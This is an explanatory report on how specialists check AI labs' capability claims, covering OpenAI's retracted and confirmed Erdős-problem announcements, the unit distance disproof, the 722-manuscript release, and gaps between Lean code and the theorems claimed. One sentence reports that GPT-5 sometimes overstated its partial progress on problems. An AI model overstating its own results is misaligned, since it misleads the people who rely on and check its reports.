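# How domain experts check the capability claims AI labs publish in mathematics, security and biology

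## What a capability claim says and what a specialist checks

A capability claim is a public statement by an AI company that its model can do, or has done, a task at a certain level. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made many such claims in 2025 and 2026. They announced that models had settled open problems in mathematics, found thousands of flaws in widely used software, weakened a candidate standard for digital signatures, or come close to giving beginners real help with dangerous biology. Governments, investors and journalists have to judge these claims, but few of them can test one.

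### Where the claims appear

Labs make their most formal claims in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. They also publish research papers and website posts, and their employees announce results on social media, where the whole claim may be two sentences and a screenshot. A social-media post doesn't have room to list every problem the model attempted, as a paper does. In all of these places, the lab chose what to report and usually ran the test itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems, similarly says that outsiders can read the usual evaluation report, but that their trust in it depends on the developer having been honest and complete.

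Labs sometimes have good reason to hold details back. A full account of a test on dangerous biology could help someone do harm, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, recommends that third parties vouch for the sensitive parts. Readers do not always accept the omissions. When Anthropic published a status report on its search for software flaws, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company refused to release details and just said "trust us".

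Even if a lab disclosed everything behind a claim, most people could not follow it well enough to check the claim. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the correctness of its own attempts at ten research-level problems "is hard to establish without expert review". The public therefore has to rely on experts and decide which ones to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought this problem both theoretically interesting and practically pressing.

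Even experts sometimes have not checked a result themselves. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes computer-checked results without having studied the proofs, and calls this basically an appeal to authority (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). A specialist may even need the lab's hardware to check a claim. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines of code. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent them a computer with 96 processor cores (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena, 2026).

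### Five questions

A specialist checking a claim has to answer several separate questions, and a lab can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Is the result correct? OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and later retracted three of them over a sign error, as Xena notes.
2. Is it new? From October 2025 AI tools helped to move about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column of a public database, mostly by finding old solutions in the literature, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*
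3. Was it hard? A problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it, a caution from the mathematician Terence Tao that The Decoder reported.
4. How much did the model do itself, and at what cost? OpenAI said in August 2026 what ten mathematical solutions had cost it, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it gave no figure for problems on which it had spent money and got nothing.
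5. What follows in practice? Schneier observed that almost none of the software flaws in Anthropic's report had a patch yet.

### Checking that a result is correct

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that some kinds of output are easy to check, since anyone can run a program to see whether it works and software can check a formal proof, but judging novelty or explanatory value takes an expert's time. Mathematics has gone furthest in making output easy to check, thanks to computer-checked proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice it requires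 software. The program most popular with mathematicians is Lean. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean's core component, the kernel, checks each inference. Producing a formal proof used to be very slow. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, while Anthropic's models produced the one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026.

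A proof that passes Lean's check is a correct proof of the statement in the code, but someone still has to compare that statement with the theorem the lab announced. Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily the two can differ. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If it is written in Lean for all natural numbers, it becomes false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and a, b and c can all be zero. This mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement would pass, but a mistake that weakens the statement can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one.

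Careful testers guard against that. Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the database of Erdős problems, built a test on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a checker that holds its own trusted copy of each statement. It accepts a submission only if the submission proves exactly that statement, adds no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones, and passes the kernel again from scratch on a separate system.

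### Correct, new and hard come apart

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is Google DeepMind's unusually frank account of how little can remain of an AI system's results after specialists check them. In December 2025, the researchers ran a system on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. The system's own checking step left 212 answers, 12 of which were too ambiguous to grade. Mathematicians found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, eight already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed new, but the team judged that none amounted to a research paper, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

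The eight solutions in the literature are prior art, meaning results that already existed, whether or not the lab knew of them. The team spent longer looking for prior art and confirming what each problem really meant than checking the mathematics. It had once counted nine new solutions, but one of the problems turned out to have been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled a question of Erdős's. A non-specialist would probably not have found that remark. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution, so even a record of the model's reasoning that shows no copying does not prove that the idea was new.

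Prior art can also cover part of a result. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem about how fast players' chances fall when they must win many copies of a quantum game at once, and left a stronger version open. OpenAI later produced a proof of that version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recognised that the proof starts where his 2016 paper left off, then gets past the limits of the old strategy with techniques that operator theorists probably know collectively. Few people could have distinguished the old parts from the new. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, and he expected to need time to digest it.

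Yuen also had a baseline, having tried an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on the problem a month before without much progress. A baseline is what people, older models or standard tools achieve on the same task with the same effort. Without one, a reader can learn little from a model's success about how difficult the task was. The age of a problem is a poor substitute. In Adamczewski and Bloom, Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But a few were famous, with many papers and partial results behind them, and Bloom calls their solution by AI a watershed.

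### Attempts, help and cost

The denominator is the number of attempts behind the reported successes, and a lab can leave it out without saying anything false. In the DeepMind figures, the success rate also depends on which denominator is used. The 13 meaningful answers are 6.5% of the 200 that people graded but under 2% of the 700 that the system tried. The five that seem new are 0.7% of the 700.

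Most labs publish less than DeepMind did here. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that labs announce successes but not failures, and often omit the number of attempts, the computing power, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They add that the people behind the announcements are probably mathematically sophisticated, and that outsiders cannot know how much human insight guided the search because nobody has published the prompts.

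They fixed these things in advance in their own test. Five models worked alone on the same 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 for each conjecture. The newest, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, resolved two, and the other four resolved none. The two successful runs cost $218 and $247, but when its failed runs are included, each solution cost roughly $10,000, some 40 times as much. That may still be a modest price for an important open problem.

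Security claims often come with a true-positive rate, a term that labs and statisticians use differently. Labs use it to mean the share of a model's reviewed findings that turn out to be real. Anthropic gave a rate of 90.6% for one set of software flaws, or 1,587 out of 1,752. Statisticians use it to mean the chance of a positive signal when the thing in question is really there, which is how Fuggetta defines it in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and a tool reports ten, of which nine are real, the lab's rate is 90% and the statistician's is 0.9%. The lab's figure also covers only reviewed findings, so it matters who chose which ones to review.

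Judging the practical consequences of a result takes another kind of knowledge. A software flaw matters if an attacker can exploit it before the maintainers fix it, and only people who know the software can say whether that is likely. Even in pure mathematics, a correct answer may not be worth much on its own. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it.

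### What an announcement is worth

Most readers will never work through the five questions, but they still have to decide how much an announcement should change their minds. Yudkowsky and So8res's *Strength of Bayesian evidence* equates the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, a measure from probability theory. For a capability claim, this is the probability of seeing the announcement if the ability is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the ability is not real. Multiplying the odds a reader gave the ability beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

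A reader of an announcement learns that a lab with certain publishing habits chose to publish a success, which is a different fact from the success itself. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates this with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If the reporter picked those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails and the chance drops to 6%, as *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* calculates.

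Suppose a lab announces, "Our model has solved an open problem." A model with real ability solves one in five such problems, and a model without it solves one in 200, by luck or because a problem happens to be easy. The lab makes the announcement if its model solves at least one problem, and otherwise publishes nothing. If the model tries n problems and the attempts are independent, the chance of an announcement is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for a model with the ability and 1 − 0.995ⁿ for a model without it. Before the announcement, the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the model has the ability.

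| Problems tried | Chance of the headline if the ability is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 93% |
| 20 | 99% | 9.5% | 10 | 78% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 39% | 2.5 | 46% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.1 | 27% |

The headline is true in every row. With 500 attempts, the lab would have published it almost regardless of what its model could do, so the ratio falls nearly to 1 and the headline should barely change the reader's view of the model. The lab could fix this by also reporting how many of the 500 attempts succeeded. The able model should solve about 100 and the other model only two or three, so either "97 of 500" or "three of 500" would practically settle which model the lab has.

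A specialist can also repair it by establishing how hard the problem was. Suppose all 500 were so hard that the weak model would solve only one in 100,000 and the able model one in 50. The weak model would then have about a 0.5% chance of producing the headline, the ratio would be about 200, and the reader's 25% would rise to 98%, even though the lab still has not said how many problems it tried.

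A company's claims usually still count as evidence when it reports selectively. Read the Sequences warns against using selective reporting as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence, and *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) adds that a convincing case for something false is often hard to make. For example, a lab whose model could do no mathematics would struggle to produce even one proof that passes Lean. The likelihood ratios for selective announcements are therefore mostly somewhat above 1, but it is hard to tell how far above.

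### The nine cases

The nine cases that follow come from 2025 and 2026. Three concern mathematics, one cryptography, three hacking and software security, and two biology. In each, a lab made a public claim, and named specialists who checked it left a record of what they examined and what they concluded. This selection leaves out claims that nobody examined in public, and specialists probably tend to check claims that are famous or that look wrong to them. The proportion of the nine that held up therefore cannot be used to estimate how often labs' claims hold up in general.

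## Erdős problems: a retracted claim in 2025 and a confirmed one in 2026

Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his problems through them, often offering a cash prize for the first solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that nobody had gathered them in one place until Thomas Bloom started a list for his own use in 2023 and put it online. By the end of October 2025 the site held 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open". AI companies were using it to test their models informally well before Adamczewski and Bloom created a formal test. OpenAI's staff announced results on these problems in October 2025 and had to delete the announcement. In May 2026 the company announced another result, which mathematicians confirmed.

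### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site when he found problem 339, which looked too approachable to be unsolved. According to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), he asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply cited a published solution. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI reported the find on X on about 11 October and made clear that the proof was not new. He wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago".

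Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then searched for solutions to the other open problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes the posts that followed. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, reported this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that they had all been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about that solved the problems.

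Weil deleted the post. According to the critic Gary Marcus in *Erdosgate*, 100,000 people viewed a similar announcement by Bubeck before he deleted it the next day and said that readers had misunderstood. Marcus did not believe the explanation. Bubeck's first post shows that he knew what GPT-5 had done, but as The Decoder pointed out, this makes it harder to excuse the later phrase "found solutions", since "found" can mean either looked up or worked out.

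The word "open" caused most of the trouble. Bloom marks a problem open if he has not seen a paper that solves it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke define it slightly differently, as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Sellke was therefore right that the problems were "listed as open" on the website, but Weil's claim that they were "previously unsolved" was false. Problem 1043, for example, appeared in print in 1958, and Pommerenke solved it in 1961.

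Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. But GPT-5 had supplied the references, and Weil left them out of his post.

### What the search was worth

Finding a forgotten solution can save a mathematician months. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students, then discovered that a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and it would take a person very long to check which citing works are relevant. GPT-5 Pro was given a screenshot of the problem's page and found the solution on the first query.

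Other solutions were hard to find because of their vocabulary or where they appeared. Problem 515 concerns integrals involving entire functions, a class of functions on the complex numbers. A 1984 paper proves a more general result about a different class, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. Pommerenke had answered problem 1043 in a brief aside between two theorems, and even the paper's reviewer missed it. Most of the supporting work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. Sellke worked for OpenAI, but anyone can look up the ten papers, so believing this account requires little trust in the company.

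Searches that find nothing also have some value. Bloom and Terence Tao began posting them on the site, and Sawhney and Sellke call them a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in the published literature. Events over the next few months showed that such searches are not conclusive.

### Sorting the old from the new

People soon began asking models to prove the open problems as well as look them up. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one, though Barreto later stressed that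 the argument closely followed earlier human work. Problem 397 was a more embarrassing case, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces to an exercise from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

Tao set up a public wiki to track AI's contributions to each problem. In a January 2026 post, he wrote that in the results so far, the more the AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. When AI worked entirely alone, its solutions were short and mostly used a standard technique, and people often found a very similar result in the literature. AI also improved existing solutions, for instance by extending a partial one to the full problem. Moderately complicated new solutions came from long exchanges between people and AI tools. For the difficult research papers, people did most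 of the mathematics and used AI for jobs like writing code and finding references.

Feng and colleagues reported Google DeepMind's systematic attempt at 700 Erdős problems. The system's answers to 212 of them passed its own checker, but only 13 of those answers correctly addressed the question Erdős had meant. The researchers sorted the 13 as follows.

| What the system did | Problems |
|---|---|
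| Solved the problem, with no earlier solution known | 2 |
| Solved one part of a problem, with no earlier solution known | 2 |
| Solved the problem, but people then found an earlier solution | 4 |
| Found an existing solution in the literature | 5 |

That leaves four results that were both correct and new, one fewer than in the study's first public version. Each reduction in the team's count was due to earlier published work, not a mathematical error. One of the four follows immediately from published results, and Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people discovered all four results years ago but did not think them worth publishing.

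They considered only problem 1051 to be of mild wider interest, and the graders could not agree on whether its proof was correct. The system had justified one step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four mathematicians accepted this, a fifth thought it too loose, and discussion did not settle the matter. The team used the answer from another run instead.

A separate DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its best system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. These successes were real, but they gave little evidence about whether AI could solve a problem that many good mathematicians had tried. In February, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had told Howlett that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

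### The unit distance problem

The many easy solutions led some people to conclude, wrongly, that all of Erdős's problems were trivialities nobody had bothered to solve. In response, Bloom published a half-joking "Top 10" of important ones on 16 April 2026, including problem 90, the unit distance problem. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had solved that problem.

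The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* uses the example of nine dots, which give eight pairs when placed in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs, and a simple grid gives about 2n when n is large. In 1946 Erdős got more pairs from a much finer grid, where one unit spans several grid steps and each point has partners at that distance in many directions. This gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly.

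Erdős conjectured, and most experts agreed, that no arrangement could do substantially better, so the exponent would always approach 1 as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), far above what he conjectured. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where any fixed positive δ is enough.

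### What was new in the method

Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid using the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For a well-chosen radius, many Gaussian integers lie on the same circle around zero. Adding any of them to a grid point moves that point by exactly the radius. If the grid is shrunk so that the radius is 1, each of these numbers becomes a shift of length 1, and more shifts give more pairs of points at distance 1.

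The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Each corresponds to a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space with f complex coordinates, where f can be arbitrarily large. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and looks for shifts that have length one in all f coordinates. It then keeps only one coordinate of each point, which projects the points onto the plane, where the shifts still have length one.

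Suppose, to simplify, that the region holds A^f points and each has B^f partners one unit away, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. Then n = A^f, and each point has n^(log B/log A) partners. The exponent stays the same however large f becomes, which Erdős thought impossible. Keeping B above 1 is difficult because there have to be enough shifts to make up for losses that also grow exponentially with f. The model did this with infinite sequences of number systems that Golod and Shafarevich had shown to exist in the 1960s.

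Most of the ingredients were thus already in the literature. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write that letting f grow without limit was a novel part of the argument. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, explains why people had not been drawn to it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number system and take more and more points from it. Every choice of system then gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing f, but he considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

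### What the mathematicians concluded

Sellke and Sawhney had asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang noted that the argument fits into a few pages, which made checking it fairly smooth. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later added a formal check, a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, and describes an independent Lean version of about 33,000 lines. Both versions take two older published theorems as given.

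The nine agreed less about how much the result showed. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, called the solution an outstanding achievement and believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He had first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guessed that this proof needed fairly few, and that "Look for a counterexample" would be a very useful one.

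Bloom's surprise also faded somewhat once he saw the construction. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unusual number systems and know the relevant theory. Few people would meet all four conditions. He thought the result taught mathematicians something about the problem but did not bring the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

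Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample in about the same time if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Her claim can't be tested, and Tsimerman warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. It doesn't contradict Alon, because nobody had a reason to assemble such a group before the model produced its proof. If Wood is right, the model's main advantage was that it spent effort where specialists saw no reason to.

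Wood also complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, which she told Scientific American would be malpractice in a human who knew that work. She also objected that the announcement did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, similarly objected that the public did not know how many prompts had failed. OpenAI did publish how often its models succeeded on this problem with different amounts of computing power, but it did not say how many other Erdős problems it had tried, only that the model was tested on "a collection" of them. That omission matters less here than it would for an obscure problem, since a weak model would be very unlikely to solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 80 years.

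### How soon people improved the result

The model's proof gave no value for δ. A simplified version in the companion remarks gives roughly 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin had raised δ to 0.014 by the day of the announcement, and published the details in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Even n^0.014 grows slowly. Leaving aside a constant factor, it is only about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points.

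The result prompted further work at once. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a question about the best possible exponent, posted on the forum MathOverflow on 21 May, an answer from two days later, and optimised versions posted as late as 6 June. The new interest also led Senger (2026) to release work he had abandoned years earlier, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, on 27 May. He had been trying to lower the upper limit of n^(4/3), which is still far above Sawin's n^1.014. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. This further work is good evidence that the result was worth having, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

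### The two announcements compared

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | Staff posts on X | Company announcement |
| Outside experts consulted first | Apparently none on the wording | Litt, Sawin, Gowers and others, over about two weeks |
| Published alongside | No paper; a full account came in November | The proof, the companion remarks and a shortened record of the model's reasoning |
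| Earlier work | Left out of Weil's post | Poorly cited in the model's paper, set out in the companion remarks |
| Outcome | Bloom corrected it and staff deleted it | Mathematicians confirmed and improved it |

Many of the same people were involved both times. Sellke, Sawhney and Bubeck knew in October that GPT-5 had found existing papers, so OpenAI had the expertise to get the claim right. A message to Bloom before Weil posted would probably have been enough to prevent the mistake. In May the company needed several kinds of specialist. Litt knew the number theory but little of the problem's history, Alon and Bloom knew the history, and Gowers said that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail.

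Readers still had to trust OpenAI on some points. The company chose the mathematicians, and Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. According to the companion remarks, the model produced the mathematics in one go and people then improved the writing with Codex, another OpenAI tool. In an email that Marcus published, the writer Cal Newport instead described mathematicians picking the counterexample out of a long transcript. The remarks are the better source, but their authors presumably had to trust OpenAI's account of this process.

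OpenAI also quoted Bloom selectively. Its announcement includes his view that the proof had taught mathematicians something new, but omits his next point, that some in the field may be disappointed by how little it had taught them. Readers could still follow a link to the rest of what he wrote, which was not possible in October.

This kind of checking takes a lot of expert time. Wang thought people might have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been even a bit longer. Nine mathematicians worked on a single proof in May, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

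## OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub. The manuscripts report solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. Most came from an internal model that the company had begun training on 28 August. OpenAI had said in a statement on 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that this model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it gave no details of them.

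OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release, puts the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI had worked very differently a month earlier on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. It ran many agents together for 88 hours, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and spent millions of dollars on computing.

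### A success rate of 9%, 6% or 45%

This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports a total of about 4,000, so the 372 are about 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 5.9% of the 4,000.

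Counting the failures also raises the cost of each full solution. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model tried about 17 problems for every one it fully solved. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. Adamczewski and Bloom's figure of about $10,000 for GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems falls within that range.

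Leech and colleagues also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. They probably mean a chart in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September. According to *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the chart shows the internal model's pass rate on a selected set of open problems peaking at nearly 48%, about three times Astra's best rate. At that rate the model would have solved about 1,900 of the 4,000.

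The two rates could differ for several innocent reasons. OpenAI selected the problems on the chart and may have favored ones that looked within reach. Astra's best rate on the chart was about 16%, but a pre-release version of Astra resolved only two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures, or 3%. The chart's peak may also reflect much more computing per problem than three hours, or several tries at each problem. And a "pass" on an internal test may be easier to get than a result the company is willing to publish. Anyone who took 45% as the model's success rate on open problems in general would have overestimated its rate of full solutions almost eightfold.

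Even so, 4,000 is a more useful number than mathematicians had for the ten solutions OpenAI announced in August. They had only a rumour, repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%.

### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to an outdated citation among the changes.

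These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. That figure isn't an error rate, because hardly anybody had read most of the papers after one day. Errors also aren't unique to AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean.

The papers' reliance on one another is more worrying than the number of corrections. One of the most important manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The model's 62-page proof that none exists for fractions relies on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A specialist who finds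 no mistake in the proof still can't vouch for the theorem until those results are confirmed.

Many of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and its answer called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A weaker model's negative verdict is poor evidence against a stronger model's proof, so a non-specialist can't find out whether the proofs are correct by asking a chatbot.

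### What the Lean proofs cover

Lean can check proofs that are unpleasant to read, and OpenAI supplied Lean code for a large part of the release. Published figures for the exact share differ.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Leech and colleagues | 42% | Complete Lean proofs |
| 11 November | Quanta Magazine | About a third | Results with formal proofs |
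| 12 November | Xena | About 45% | Papers with some Lean code |

OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, which may account for the rise from 42% to 45%. But of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. Excluding those leaves about 252, or 35% of 722, which is close to Quanta's figure. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" will probably assume so.

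Lech's conjecture, one of these cases, concerns multiplicity, a whole number that algebraists use to measure how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. The conjecture says that multiplicity cannot fall when one passes from one algebraic system to another in a certain well-behaved way. It has been open since 1960, and the model's paper contains a claimed proof of it with no restrictions. Xena found that the theorem in the accompanying code was Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is already an impressive result but isn't Lech's conjecture. Lean has therefore verified the corollary, but the claimed proof of the conjecture still needs a human referee or more code.

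In December, OpenAI again claimed more than Lean had checked. It posted six papers about four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure from the standard sphere, meaning that calculus works differently on them. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many, which the proof of a single counterexample does not establish.

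Even when the code states the main theorem, someone has to confirm that the code states it correctly. This can be quick. One of the most celebrated results, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines to state and uses the definition of that function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. In other cases, Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of supporting code.

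Axiom's version of the classification of finite simple groups is even harder to check. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. The theorem is that a certain list of groups is complete, so if a mistaken definition had replaced a group on the list with a different one, the theorem would probably have been false and impossible to prove. That argument doesn't work for every theorem, since a mistake in a definition can also make a statement easier to prove.

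Lean itself could also be at fault. In August 2026, its developers published a post-mortem on a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let the program accept a false proof. According to Xena, it is too simple to conclude from this that a Lean check means little, or to assume that every paper with Lean code is correct. Xena reports no reason to expect that OpenAI's Lean proofs will fail any of these tests, but nobody had run the tests systematically by mid-November.

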